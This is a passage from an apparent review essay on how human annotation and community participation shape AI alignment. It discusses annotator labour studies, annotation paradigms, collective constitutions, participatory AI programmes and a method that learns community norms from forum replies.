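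Miceli and Posada (2022), in *The Data-Production Dispositif*, describe a platform worker in Venezuela, whom they call Gonzalo, who had to decide which social media posts were hateful. The instructions gave simple examples, but the real posts required interpretation. Gonzalo explained that the client wouldn't regard a sentence like "kick the latinos out" as hateful, although a Latino annotator would read it differently. An annotator who labels it hateful anyway is marked wrong. The dataset keeps the client's answer, and the annotator's disagreement shows up only as a lower accuracy score.

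Miceli and Posada found three automatic checks on the platforms they studied. The last two columns of this table follow from how each check works:

| What the program compares with the worker's answer | Careless worker | Sincere dissenter |
|---|---|---|
| The same worker's earlier answer to the same item | Often fails | Usually passes |
| A label the client already has | Often fails | Fails |
| The most common answer among other workers | Often fails | Fails |

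A few sincere disagreements can put a worker below target. Someone who disagrees with the expected answer on one item in 20 and matches it on the rest scores 95%, which misses the 97% target that one GlobalLogic worker described. They would score 100% if they gave the expected answer on those items too. A careless worker who slips on one item in 20 also scores 95%, so a client can't tell from the score whether it is about to lose a careless worker or one who sincerely disagrees.

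Clients on these platforms warned in their instructions that they would ban workers who gave poor answers and not pay them. One such message began "We value your individual opinion". A ban can also cost workers money they have already earned, because the platforms pay out only after a worker's balance reaches $5 to $12.

Many online worker groups responded by sharing guides to help members stay close to the majority's answers and keep their accuracy scores high. When workers coordinate like this, their agreement is no longer good evidence that they reached the same judgement independently.

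### What the fieldwork found

Miceli and Posada studied three platforms in Venezuela and an outsourcing firm in Buenos Aires between 2019 and 2021. They analysed 210 instruction documents, did some of the platform tasks themselves, and held 55 interviews with workers, managers and clients. They found that clients' categories often made little sense to the people applying them. One task required workers to sort faces into racial groups chosen by a US company, and many of the Latin American interviewees found those groups meaningless. Another client told workers not to count antisemitic images as racist, and if workers follow that instruction, hiring Jewish annotators won't change how those images are labelled.

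At the Buenos Aires firm, managers held meetings to make sure everyone on a team interpreted the data the same way. An engineer at a German company that buys labelled data defined noise as "what doesn't fit your guidelines", a definition under which an unusual but sincere judgement counts as noise.

*Between Subjectivity and Imposition* (Miceli, Schuessler and Yang, 2020) combined fieldwork at annotation firms in Buenos Aires and Sofia with 24 interviews. In one project, a potential client let the Buenos Aires team invent its own categories for vehicles at a petrol station, but the team still tried to guess which categories the client would value most. A reviewer, Elisabeth, recalled an earlier project in which she had been sure of her interpretation until the client rejected it. She then decided that she had been wrong, so the correction seems to have changed her opinion as well as her label.

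But most annotators in this study saw nothing to object to. Workers in Sofia, most of them refugees from the Middle East, labelled people in photographs by sex, age and ethnicity, and said the answers were obvious. Miceli and colleagues think the workers had come to accept the client's categories as natural. A simpler explanation is that they agreed with the categories or didn't care about them, in which case the client's instructions didn't override any view of their own. It is hard to tell the two explanations apart from interviews. Some workers also preferred clear instructions because open-ended tasks felt overwhelming.

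The two studies appear to cover the same Buenos Aires firm and quote some of the same people, so they are not fully independent. They mostly concern images and short texts, whereas alignment work often involves comparing a chatbot's answers. They are strong evidence of how clients and managers control how data is interpreted, but they didn't measure how many labels changed as a result.

### Asking for an opinion or for a rule

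An experiment with hateful posts provides that kind of measurement. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, distinguish *descriptive* tasks, which ask for the annotator's own opinion, from *prescriptive* tasks, which ask the annotator to apply somebody else's rule. They randomly assigned 60 people to three groups of 20, and every group labelled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not:

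| What the group received | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| A question about their personal feeling | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| A question about the criteria for hate speech, with a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |
| The same question about criteria, with detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

Fleiss' kappa measures agreement beyond chance, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Detailed guidelines removed most of the disagreement in Röttger and colleagues' experiment, which didn't vary pay or job security. The result fills part of the gap left by the training experiments, but the researchers didn't train a model on the labels.

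The short definition didn't increase agreement. People who were given it disagreed about much the same posts as people who were asked for their own opinion, which suggests that they too relied on their own views. Peter and Devlin's claim should therefore apply much better to projects where the developer says little more than "choose the more helpful answer", because annotators' backgrounds can still affect the labels. Recruiting different people may change very little if the developer supplies long guidelines with worked examples.

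Several newer datasets, including PRISM and Meta's Community Alignment, deliberately collect opinions. *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026) had 100 people each rate how harmful 150 prompts were, from 0 to 100. They saw an example for each end of the scale, and the instructions told them to use their own values in between. Penalising people for disagreeing with the majority in a project like this would destroy the information that the researchers want.

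Rule tasks are also useful. A company that moderates posts needs to apply its policy consistently, and disagreement between annotators can reveal mistakes or unclear guidelines. If the company publishes its rules, as Anthropic does with its constitution, outsiders can challenge them. Some tasks also have right answers. One platform's training warned workers that a self-driving car could crash if they labelled a police car as an ordinary car, and correcting that mistake doesn't silence a minority.

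Even in rule tasks, Röttger and colleagues recommend a varied group of annotators, because no guidelines cover every case and people fill the gaps with their own judgement. Problems arise when a client treats a question about values as if it had one right answer. If the client expects a calorie target in reply to the weight-loss prompt, a member of the eating-disorder support group who chooses the gentler reply gets the same mark as someone who didn't read either answer.

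### When people have no settled opinion

An annotator may have no opinion for supervision to suppress. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that developers often train on answers with no real opinion behind them. They draw on a 1964 study in which people answered the same political questions months apart, and many gave what looked like random answers.

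Ghafouri and colleagues place annotators' responses on a range. At one end are *non-attitudes*, answers people give only because the task requires one, when they have no opinion. In the middle are *constructed preferences*, which people form on the spot from whatever seems important. At the other end are settled preferences, which stay much the same over time and across different wordings. Someone who has never thought about eating disorders might choose the calorie target today for its clear numbers and the gentler reply next week for its kindness. A support group member who has seen calorie targets harm people would probably choose the gentler reply both times.

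Ghafouri and colleagues searched PRISM for unstable responses and found 44 cases where a person's ratings of the same answer to the same prompt differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale. They classified 25 of these as non-attitudes and 14 as constructed preferences. One person had rated "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. These scores could still be reasonable, because PRISM participants often rated several answers side by side, and a plain greeting might deserve a lower score next to a better one. The 44 cases include only inconsistent ratings, so they don't show how common non-attitudes are overall.

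PluriHarms gives a better idea of how often ratings are unstable. For three pairs of prompts that made the same request in different words, 71% of the paired ratings were within 15 points of each other, but 17% differed by more than 30. One person rated one version of a request to sabotage a nuclear reactor's safety systems 100 and the other 0. Most ratings were fairly stable, but a developer can't treat every one as a considered judgement.

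Carelessness explains some of the inconsistency, but Ghafouri and colleagues report inconsistencies even among people who passed attention checks. Demographic traits barely predicted who would be inconsistent, so recruiting from different groups wouldn't solve the problem.

### What a consistency filter removes

Ghafouri and colleagues report that filtering out the more inconsistent annotators flips the majority harm label for 18.6% of the PluriHarms prompts, but their appendix supports a smaller figure. They repeatedly drew five annotators at random and took the majority verdict on whether each prompt was harmful. Compared with drawing from all annotators, drawing only from the more consistent half changed the verdict for 17 of the 150 prompts (11.3%), and drawing only from the less consistent half changed it for 11. The reported 18.6% may come from adding these together, which gives 28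 prompts, or 18.7%.

An 11% change would still matter for a safety dataset. But this filter removes half of the annotators, and removing a random half would probably change some close verdicts too.

The filter's definition of inconsistency is also a problem. It is based on how much a person's ratings vary within a theme, such as self-harm, rather than on whether they answer the same question the same way twice. The filter divides this variation by how much the person's ratings vary across random sets of the same number of prompts. A ratio near 1 means that their ratings vary as much within the theme as across unrelated prompts.

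Suppose two people's ratings normally have a variance of 900, which is a standard deviation of 30 points. They each rate five prompts about self-harm:

| Ratings | Variance within the theme | Inconsistency ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 60, 60, 70, 70, 70 | 30 | 0.03 |
| 5, 5, 95, 95, 95 | 2,430 | 2.7 |

By this measure, the person in the bottom row is very inconsistent, but they may have noticed that three of the prompts could help someone hurt themselves and the other two couldn't. Li and colleagues wrote the prompts to range from harmless to clearly harmful, so a careful judge has good reason to rate prompts on the same theme differently. A support group member could look unreliable because they can tell a dangerous question about dieting from an innocent one.

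The filter would also make the dataset stricter, because the more consistent half of raters scored prompts as about 13 points more harmful on average. Ghafouri and colleagues see this as evidence that inconsistent ratings bias the results towards permissiveness, but the filter could equally be removing people who sincerely hold more permissive views. The researchers accept that strict filters can exclude valid judgements and leave open whether filtering produces better reward models.

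Developers need to catch careless work, and repeating a few items is a safer way to do it. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5% to 8% of each person's items, with at least 20 other items between an item and its repeat. In their example, 500 repeats would add $250 to a $5,000 project. The check often catches people who click at random, but it doesn't fail a sincere dissenter who gives the same unusual answer twice.

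It would still miss some problems. Someone who always clicks the answer on the left is perfectly consistent unless the developer swaps the answers' positions. Two annotators can also both be consistent but understand the question differently, for example if one takes "helpful" to mean informative and the other emotionally supportive. Labels for the weight-loss prompt depend on which meaning an annotator has in mind, so a developer would have to ask annotators what they meant.

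### Annotators who ask a chatbot

Crowdworkers can also avoid making a judgement by letting a chatbot do the task. *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West, 2023) used keystroke records and a text classifier to estimate that 33–46% of workers on Amazon's MTurk had used language models to summarise a text. A follow-up, *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (2023), put the figure at about 30%. Asking workers not to use chatbots and making it harder, for example by disabling copy and paste, cut this by about half. The chatbot-assisted summaries were good but resembled one another, which is a serious drawback for a project seeking varied views.

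The newest estimate of chatbot use among crowdworkers varies widely between platforms. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) surveyed 250 people in the US about drones and privacy in July and August 2025. They suspected chatbot use in fewer than 10% of responses on Prolific but more than 80% on MTurk, although the pay was the same. They could not confirm which responses came from a chatbot and relied largely on signs such as pasted text. On Prolific, they found no sign of chatbot use among people they had asked not to use one. Blocking copy and paste on MTurk lowered the quality of the answers.

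Another study found much lower figures, but it looked for software that completes whole surveys, while Xu and Malkin mostly looked for people who paste in a chatbot's text. According to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026), the study flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies, and about 16% of 400 responses from MTurk, as probably not written by a human. Prolific paid for the study and built the detection tool. Sean Westwood, a political scientist who had shown that chatbots could complete surveys, objected that outside researchers couldn't test the tool.

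Researchers who collect written answers from crowdworkers don't always notice when a chatbot wrote them. In *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026), 44 of 100 researchers who had collected such answers reported seeing chatbot-written ones. The others may have prevented chatbot use, missed it or never checked for it.

None of these estimates covers preference comparisons, where an annotator could ask a chatbot which answer is better and click on it without pasting anything. If 30% of annotators did this in the earlier weight-loss example, and the chatbot always chose the calorie target, that answer's share of wins would rise from 50.7% to about 65%. Some of the feedback the developer paid humans to give would then come from a chatbot, however diverse the annotators were.

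### The missing test of pay and job security

Low pay, short deadlines and tiredness could all push annotators towards the safest or quickest answer. Xu and Malkin ran a limited test of workload, comparing a five-minute survey with a ten-minute one at the same hourly rate on Prolific. Survey length affected chatbot use less than the choice of platform did, but ten minutes is too short to reveal much about fatigue over a nine-hour shift. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend realistic deadlines and pay that doesn't penalize careful work, but they didn't test either.

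Clients told Miceli and Posada that outsourcing firms produced better data than the cheaper platforms, but by good data they largely meant data that followed their instructions. Their claim therefore doesn't necessarily show that better jobs lead to better labels. Workers at the Buenos Aires firm had regular salaries and still deferred to the client. A steady job may remove the fear of a sudden ban without making workers more willing to disagree with the client.

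These studies therefore don't establish that low pay or job insecurity removes minority views from the data. To test this, researchers could recruit people who have already said they would reject a calorie target, such as members of eating-disorder recovery groups, and give them all the same answers to compare. They could randomly assign some to be paid for every completed comparison and others to lose pay or future work when they didn't choose the expected answer. If those who risked losing pay or work chose the calorie target more often, insecurity would be changing the labels.

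The researchers would also need to vary the guidelines, because Röttger and colleagues found that detailed instructions can remove most disagreement without any such threat. If guidelines were the main reason disagreement disappeared, better pay and more secure jobs wouldn't bring the support group's judgement into the data.

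## Projects that collect norms from the community itself

If guidelines determine most labels before annotation starts, the eating-disorder support group has more to gain from writing the guidelines than from supplying annotators. Several projects have let groups write, or at least contribute to, a model's rules. A newer method learns from replies that an online community has already accepted, without asking its members for rules.

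### The case for decentralising alignment

Peter and Devlin start from the philosopher Michel Foucault's idea that powerful institutions shape what counts as knowledge, and that this knowledge makes their power look normal. A base model has absorbed many views from the internet, and alignment lets its developer choose which of them the model repeats to a worldwide audience. When a model stereotypes a group or leaves out that group's side of history, Peter and Devlin think the harm comes from whom the model is aligned with, not simply from misalignment.

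They argue that more inclusive datasets can't fix this because the company still decides what to do with the data. They want communities to take over some of that control, which they say requires context, pluralism and participation. Context means settling who will use a model, and for what, before deciding how it should behave. Pluralism means leaving room for conflicting values instead of merging them into one standard. Participation means having a real say in how the model is trained and tested.

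What this requires depends on the product, so Peter and Devlin work through two imaginary ones:

| | Chatbot that informs voters | Characters in a video game |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Parties, citizens and independent monitors, with a public body in charge | Each community that the game depicts |
| How it handles disagreement | Presents a range of reasonable positions | Gives each character one perspective |
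| Training | RLHF, for consistent answers | A small add-on for each community |

The add-on would use *low-rank adaptation*, or LoRA, which leaves the original model unchanged and trains a much smaller set of changes to it. A community could make its own add-on, license it to a game studio, and withdraw the licence if it disliked a storyline. Members who disagreed with the add-on could make another. Peter and Devlin warn against shortcuts such as merging an "elderly" add-on with a "working class" one, which could become an excuse for not asking elderly working-class people.

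The support group has a stake in both kinds of product. An assistant on its own forum is like the game character, since nobody else needs to agree on how it talks. A general chatbot's answer about losing weight is more like the voter tool, because it goes to everyone who asks, so the group would have to negotiate with others over it.

Peter and Devlin admit that many communities lack the time, money and skills to train anything, and they leave open who would pay. They also accept that a group advocating violence shouldn't get a platform, so someone outside the community has to keep a veto. Their proposal is untested as a whole, but several projects have tried parts of it.

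### Focus groups and a public vote

For *STELA*, a Google DeepMind team (Bergman, Marchal and colleagues, 2024) held a series of discussions with four historically underrepresented groups in the United States to learn what each wanted from AI systems. Peter and Devlin put the number of participants at 44, or about 11 per group. That is enough people to identify a concern, but too few to estimate how common it is in the group.

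Peter and Devlin think well of the format, which gave people decent pay and time to argue. They object that the researchers then merged the discussions into a single set of general rules. One rule, that a model "should not pretend to know the user personally", is sensible for a search assistant, but a game character meant to be the player's old friend would have to break it. Participants also had no power over how any model would use the rules.

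Anthropic ran a much larger project with the Collective Intelligence Project, an organisation that works on public input into AI. Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Constitutional AI*, recruited 1,002 US adults who matched the population by age, gender, income and region. They couldn't match for race because the survey company didn't track it. They also screened out anyone who had never read about generative AI or discussed it with family and friends.

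Participants used a version of Polis, a website where people propose statements and vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on one another's. They submitted 1,127 statements about how a chatbot should behave and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers removed duplicates, nonsense, offensive statements and requests that training couldn't meet, which left 275.

To choose among these, Huang and colleagues used a score designed to stop a majority from overruling everyone else. Software first sorted the voters by how they had voted, and found two opinion groups of 708 and 386 people. A statement's *group-aware consensus* is the share of group A that agrees multiplied by the share of group B that agrees. Three invented statements show how it works:

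| Statement | Agreement in group A | Agreement in group B | Overall agreement | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Popular in both groups | 90% | 85% | 88% | 0.77 |
| Popular mainly in the larger group | 90% | 40% | 72% | 0.36 |
| Opposed only by a community that makes up 8% of group A | 92% | 100% | 95% | 0.92 |

The researchers set the cut-off at 0.723 so that the result would contain 95 distinct ideas, as Anthropic's own constitution does. The second statement would easily win an ordinary vote but falls below the cut-off, so the score protects group B. It gives the community in the third row almost no protection, because the software never identified that community as a group.

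Finding more groups would protect more minorities but leave fewer rules, because a rule that five groups each supported at 90% would score only 0.59. The score also lets a group block a rule but not get one adopted on its own. If the support group proposed that a model should ask how people are before giving them calorie targets, and most other people chose "pass", the proposal would fail.

Votes were usually not close, and Huang and colleagues conclude that participants largely agreed about how chatbots should behave. But the method selects for agreement, and people agree more easily on general statements. Anthropic lists two statements that were excluded because the opinion groups disagreed. One put the common good above individual rights, and the other put individual liberty above collective welfare. A model still has to answer questions that depend on that choice. With both statements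 excluded, either the developer makes the choice or the model's earlier training determines it.

### What the public's rules changed

Huang and colleagues trained two models that differed only in their constitutions, one written by the public and the other by Anthropic. The models did equally well on tests of general knowledge and school maths, and people who compared their answers found little difference in helpfulness or harmlessness.

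The public's model gave less biased answers in all nine categories of a test for social stereotypes. The improvement was comparatively large for disability, which fits the public's request for a model that adapts to disabled people. The public's model was also more likely to answer contentious questions that evidence can settle. When the researchers asked whether the moon landing was faked, it explained why scientists think the landing was real, while the other model refused to answer.

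On political survey questions, though, the public's model matched Americans' opinions less well, by two or three percentage points across the political spectrum. Huang and colleagues think this is because it declined to give an opinion more often, as the public's rules on impartiality would suggest. A model can therefore match people's opinions less closely because it does what they asked, and audits that compare models with opinion polls would count this as a failure.

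These differences suggest that the rules had an effect, but the researchers had no direct measure of how well the model followed them. They also left the model to resolve conflicts between rules.

About half of the public constitution's 95 ideas were also in Anthropic's, so nearly 50 were new. Peter and Devlin report that Anthropic adopted only one principle from the public constitution in later models. This was the disability-rights principle in Claude 3, which Anthropic credited to the project. Anthropic may have adopted other ideas without saying so, and it had set out to test a method, not to hold a binding vote. Still, the model trained on the public constitution performed about as well as the one trained on Anthropic's, so the results gave no strong technical reason to adopt only one principle.

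Anthropic has since written a new constitution, which it treats as the final authority on how Claude should behave. According to ITPro's *What Anthropic's constitution changes mean for the future of Claude*, experts in fields such as law, psychology and philosophy helped write it. In Coyne's terms for annotators, the experts and the 1,002 members of the public supplied evidence, and Anthropic kept the authority.

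### OpenAI's ten experiments

OpenAI's Democratic Inputs to AI programme gave ten teams $100,000 each in 2023 to design ways for the public to take part in decisions about AI. For *How Democratic is Open AI's Democratic Inputs Program?*, Moats and Ganguly (2025) read the teams' reports, contacted all ten teams and interviewed members of about half. They found that most teams assumed participation should work at large scale, concern one general model, follow one procedure, produce abstract principles, aim for consensus and use a representative sample.

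Many of these assumptions came from OpenAI's call for proposals, which asked for online methods and at least 500 participants. A support group with 200 active members couldn't have met that minimum by itself. Moats and Ganguly argue that small groups will stay marginal in exercises like these, because larger blocs outvote them or organisers start with the wrong idea of their concerns.

Some teams did collect norms from communities directly. Ubuntu-AI worked with African artists on an image generator that could trace its output to particular artists so they could be paid. Inclusive AI sought out disabled people in the United States and people in the Global South. Case Law for AI asked participants to choose answers to specific situations, then varied the details. In one case, a tenant wanted advice about a guest who wouldn't leave, and the team could change where the apartment was or how long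 the guest had stayed.

Cases would suit the weight-loss prompt better than principles, because a medical forum and the support group could accept the same principles and still disagree about the answer. The disagreement would be obvious if a developer asked both groups to choose a reply to a forum member who has mentioned being in recovery and asks, "How can I lose weight fast?" Covering enough cases is difficult, as is deciding what to do when people disagree about one.

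OpenAI said from the start that the results wouldn't bind it. Marci Harris of the civic technology organisation PopVox argued that an exercise with nothing at stake is just "market research". Several teams had the impression that OpenAI wasn't very interested in the results, and some suspected that it already had a plan, but the teams said that OpenAI didn't try to steer their work. Moats and Ganguly don't doubt that the people involved meant well.

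A harsher term for this is *participation-washing*, which Peter and Devlin take from Sloane and colleagues. It means using the appearance of inclusion to hide cheap or free labour from people who get no meaningful influence over the system. The term doesn't obviously apply to a consultation that pays people properly and tells them it is only research. It would apply if the company adopted one idea and later described its product as shaped by the public.

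Moats and Ganguly also held a small session with teachers in Kolkata, whom they found through personal contacts. They expected the teachers to object to ChatGPT's Western examples, and asked whether a quiz sentence about a fox would confuse students. A teacher said it wouldn't. One teacher was more worried that students everywhere would learn to predict the questions if all schools used the same chatbot. This concern would probably not have come up in a vote on principles that the researchers had drafted beforehand.

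### Rules for a particular job

The teachers could be specific because they were trying out a particular tool. In *CALMA*, Soni, Raman and Hadfield-Menell (2025) built a procedure around this kind of trial and applied it to a chatbot that teaches history to high-school students in India. In *STELA*, the researchers had chosen the sample conversations and themes, whereas Soni and colleagues wanted participants to decide what the chatbot should be judged on.

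The researchers ran the procedure with 11 MIT students, all US citizens, and 15 professionals from India, and paid them $17 an hour. Participants first practised on an unrelated example, so that the researchers wouldn't suggest ideas to them. They then talked to the chatbot about any historical topic they liked, labelled what they noticed in its answers, and grouped the labels. Finally, each group met to agree on a list of qualities that matter in a history tutor.

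The MIT students and the Indian group both wanted a tutor that gave sources, showed empathy and answered at the right level of difficulty. The MIT students also wanted it to admit what it didn't know. The Indian group wanted it to challenge questions with false premises and not tell students how to think. Both groups complained of "bias", but the Indian participants mostly meant religious and colonial bias, while the MIT students were more concerned with slavery and the treatment of Indigenous people.

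The Indian group's list had 11 items and the MIT group's had six, but the difference may be due more to how the meetings went than to culture. Six MIT students met in person, while 12 Indian participants met by video, lost time to technical problems and had less chance to combine similar items. Afterwards, the Indian participants were split over whether the discussion had helped them reach consensus. Some blamed the lack of time, and others blamed their own inflexibility. Soni and colleagues stress that neither group represents a community.

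A list of qualities also doesn't settle the hardest question, which is how much of each quality a community wants. A medical forum and the support group might both choose "detail" and "warmth" but want very different amounts of each. One participant found it hard to separate this question from which qualities matter, because people's views on a quality are what make them notice it. Soni and colleagues didn't train a model, but they suggest using such lists to write guidelines for annotators. That could help the support group, provided it also got to say which quality comes first.

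Participants need some practice before they can do this well. In *Empowering Community-Driven Determination of Values for Language Models*, the thesis in which the procedure began, Raman (2024) argues that people who don't know the technology contribute less. Some early labels in the pilot were bland, such as "summary" and "introduction", but the labels became more thoughtful after the researchers improved the training.

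For *Fine-Tuning as Repair?* (2026), Dal Molin and Rowe prepared a dataset with 65 participants, used it to fine-tune Llama 3.1 8B, and had 19 other people test the result for gender bias in conversation. Using separate testers is a good precaution, because participants may favor a model they helped to make. Dal Molin and Rowe present the work as a proof of concept for training that respects participants' consent and expertise, rather than as a measurement of how much such training achieves.

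### When a community gets its own model

The Collective Intelligence Project's *Community Models* comes closest to a model that belongs to a community. Its free tool lets any group propose principles, vote on them and select them by group-aware consensus. To apply the principles without retraining, a model checks the group's constitution for each question, drafts an answer, compares the draft with the principles and revises it.

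One of the groups, the Second Life Project, consists of people returning from long prison terms. They needed somewhere to ask questions they couldn't safely ask a therapist, because therapists who work for parole departments can pass on what they hear. Under their constitution, the model should send people to a lawyer before a parole officer. This rule clearly reflects the community's own needs, and a well-meaning outsider could easily have written the opposite.

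Journalists in Sri Lanka wanted a model that could explain technology policy in Sinhala, Tamil and English. A network of Nigerian influencers wanted one that warned about misinformation and privacy and offered local solutions before foreign ones. All three groups finished their constitutions, but few of their members used the models much afterward.

The Collective Intelligence Project explains that most people use chatbots alone and can tell a good chatbot what they need. It also found that groups agree quickly on "be respectful" but struggle to name something specific that current models get wrong. It now thinks shared rules matter most where people can't change the system themselves, such as a school, a hospital or a court. An eating-disorder clinic that gave its patients a chatbot would be an example, since patients couldn't rewrite the clinic's instructions.

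Low use doesn't show whether the constitutions improved the answers. Finding out would require comparing answers with and without the constitutions, which the organisation suggests as a next step.

Anyone can claim to speak for a community in a system like this. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Community Model Library* lists 22 models, including the three above, as well as one for a university class and one based on quotations from the film director Werner Herzog. This openness is harmless when people are experimenting, but it would matter if a company or public body adopted one of these constitutions as representative of a whole group.

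### Learning from accepted replies

Meetings and votes take effort, and some people don't want to discuss sensitive experiences with researchers. In March 2026, Gerard and Volkova proposed using what online communities have already written. Members reply to some posts and ignore others, vote comments up or down, and remove what they won't tolerate. Over time, the replies that remain indicate the community's norms.

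Their method, Density-Guided Response Optimization (DGRO), turns those replies into preference comparisons:

1. A program converts each accepted reply into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that acts like a position on a map. Replies with similar meanings get positions close together.
2. For a new post, the program finds the most similar earlier posts (150 in the main tests) and collects the replies to them.
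3. It calculates how tightly those replies cluster around each candidate response.
4. It records the candidate in the denser area as preferred and the other as rejected.
5. DPO trains a language model on these pairs.

For a candidate response and n earlier replies, the density is proportional to

(1/n) × Σ e^(−d² / 2σ²)

where d is the distance from the candidate to each reply and σ sets how quickly a reply's influence fades. Suppose there are only three earlier replies. If a calorie plan is 2σ, 2σ and 3σ away from them, its density is 0.09. If a reply that asks how the person is doing is 0.5σ, 1σ and 2σ away, its density is 0.54. The method would record the second as the preferred answer, although nobody compared the two.

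Using only similar posts is important because a brisk, practical reply may be common on a support forum overall, since people often ask where to find a clinic, but still be wrong for someone in distress.

Gerard and Volkova first tested the density score on Reddit comments where votes had already shown which of two replies people preferred. The table gives how often each approach picked the preferred reply, when guessing would be right half the time:

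| Reddit community | Density among a random sample of replies | Density among replies to similar posts | Supervised reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| r/askhistorians | 60% | 72% | 74% |
| r/askhr | 68% | 71% | 75% |
| r/asksciencefiction | 49% | 65% | 72% |
| r/asksocialscience | 59% | 64% | 80% |
| r/changemyview | 57% | 61% | 68% |
| r/askbaking | 53% | 60% | 65% |
| r/askculinary | 51% | 57% | 72% |

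On average, the local version was right 64% of the time and the supervised model 72%. Density therefore achieved nearly two-thirds of the supervised model's advantage over guessing, even though it uses no votes. The local version did very well among historians and badly among cooks, perhaps because good historical answers have a recognisable style, while the quality of a cooking answer depends on whether the advice is right.

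However, this test used a weak definition of acceptance. The collection of earlier replies mixed those that had won the vote with those that had lost, without labeling which were which. The method therefore identified the more typical reply, and typical replies win more often than not.

Gerard and Volkova then trained models for communities that had no preference comparisons. Three were health support communities, on Reddit, Twitter and specialist forums, and the fourth documented a conflict on the Russian social network VK. Judges compared the results with those of simpler approaches to the same small model, Pythia-2.8B:

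| DGRO compared with | How often judges preferred DGRO |
|---|---|
| The model without any community data | 72–81% |
| The model with examples from the community in its prompt | 60–66% |
| The model trained to imitate the community's posts | 54–58% |

Most of the improvement seems to come from simply training on the community's writing, since DGRO only narrowly beat plain imitation. The judges were three language models, whose combined verdicts matched the majority of an expert panel on 78% of 200 sampled examples. The results are decent evidence that the replies sounded right for each community, but they don't show that members would want them from a machine.

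### Who counts as the community

DGRO learns from the people who post. Gerard and Volkova point out that it misses people who only read or who have left. If calorie talk drove some people away from a support forum, the remaining posts would make its members look more comfortable with calorie talk than the original members were.

The method also favours the majority among those who post. If nine in ten replies to similar posts offer practical tips and one in ten offers sympathy, a practical candidate will have about nine times the density of a sympathetic one, assuming both kinds cluster equally tightly. The method was most accurate where voters agreed most. The problem of pooling therefore recurs within the community, and the method does not identify opinion groups as Polis does.

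A community's norms can also be dangerous. Members of a health forum may encourage one another in habits that make them ill, and DGRO would learn this norm as readily as a good one. Organised voting could also lead it to learn a norm that few members hold. Gerard and Volkova say that any correction has to come from outside the method, for example by filtering the posts or adding safety training. In a focus group, people at least have the chance to object, although they may keep quiet when everyone else agrees.

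Whoever filters the posts has to decide which norms are harmful, and Peter and Devlin want to shift that power away from developers. A clinician's veto on advice that endangers patients seems easier to defend than a company's veto on advice that merely embarrasses the company. A community would need to know beforehand which kind of veto it was accepting and who could use it.

Consent is another problem. Gerard and Volkova used public posts, had approval from an ethics board, worked with clinical experts, and had good reason not to ask members for labels. But people on a support forum write for one another, and few will have expected their posts to train a model that imitates them. Gerard and Volkova warn against treating acceptance as consent, and recommend consulting sensitive communities before deploying such a model.

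People can withdraw consent more easily when a system looks up their material instead of training on it. In *Collective Narrative Grounding*, Gao, Yousufi and Thebault-Spieker (2026) collected stories about local places from 24 people in Atlanta. The stories were meant for a system that would retrieve relevant ones when someone asks a question. Community members who checked the stories could remove material at any time. Without the stories, GPT-5 answered only 4 of 20 local questions fully correctly. The stories often contained the missing facts, but the researchers didn't test whether adding the stories improved the answers. The project also deals with facts about a place, which are easier to write down than how people there want a model to talk.

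DGRO may not suit the smallest communities. On Reddit, it came close to its best accuracy with between 50 and 1,450 pairs of comments, but the four communities in the main test had between 43,000 and 9.2 million posts. Gerard and Volkova advise against using it for communities that are small, divided or changing quickly, which they say still need explicit human judgements. These communities include many of the groups that have the most trouble getting heard.

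### Repeating the work for thousands of groups

CommunityBench alone covers 6,919 Reddit communities. At the $100,000 that OpenAI gave each team, a project for every community would cost about $690 million. That estimate is too high because the grants paid people to invent procedures that others could reuse. If 15 members of each community worked for ten hours at CALMA's rate of $17 an hour, paying them would cost about $18 million. The largest developers could afford that, but organisers, translators and moderators would add a great deal to the cost. Norms also change, so someone would have to repeat the work.

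Smaller developers and volunteer forums couldn't pay for much of this, so it is tempting to rely on goodwill. A support group's moderators already work for free. If they also write a constitution for free and a company uses it to sell a better chatbot, the company gains unpaid labour, but the moderators gain influence only if the company follows it. Peter and Devlin propose licensing partly for this reason, and cite Māori communities that license data about themselves and decide who may use it. DGRO requires no extra hours, but it uses years of unpaid writing and gives the writers nothing in return unless someone adds an agreement.

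### Giving a general model the written rules

A much cheaper option is to paste a community's rules into a general model's instructions. The support group could write a page of rules in an afternoon, such as asking how the person is first, not giving calorie targets, and suggesting professional help when someone seems to be in danger. Members could read the rules, argue about them and change them the next day, which they can't do with a density estimate or an add-on full of numbers.

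The evidence on how well this works is indirect. Community Models gave a model written rules, but reported how much people used it rather than how good its answers were. Naming a relationship forum in the prompt moved van Nuenen's models only partway towards the forum's advice, but that prompt stated no rules. On CommunityBench, a community's raw conversations helped models most. This suggests that a page of rules should include some examples. The community would have to choose these and get permission from the people who wrote them.

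Judges preferred Gerard and Volkova's method to examples in a prompt 60–66% of the time. But Pythia-2.8B is a small model from 2023, and current models are far better at following instructions and learning from examples. None of these projects gave a strong model a community's own rules and had members compare its answers with those of a specially trained model. Until someone does, putting rules and a few examples in the prompt is probably the sensible first choice for a forum that runs its own assistant, and training is worth the trouble only for norms that members recognise but can't put into words.

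Written rules apply only where someone has installed them. A member of the support group who asks an ordinary chatbot "How can I lose weight fast?" gets the developer's default answer unless they have saved the group's rules in their settings.
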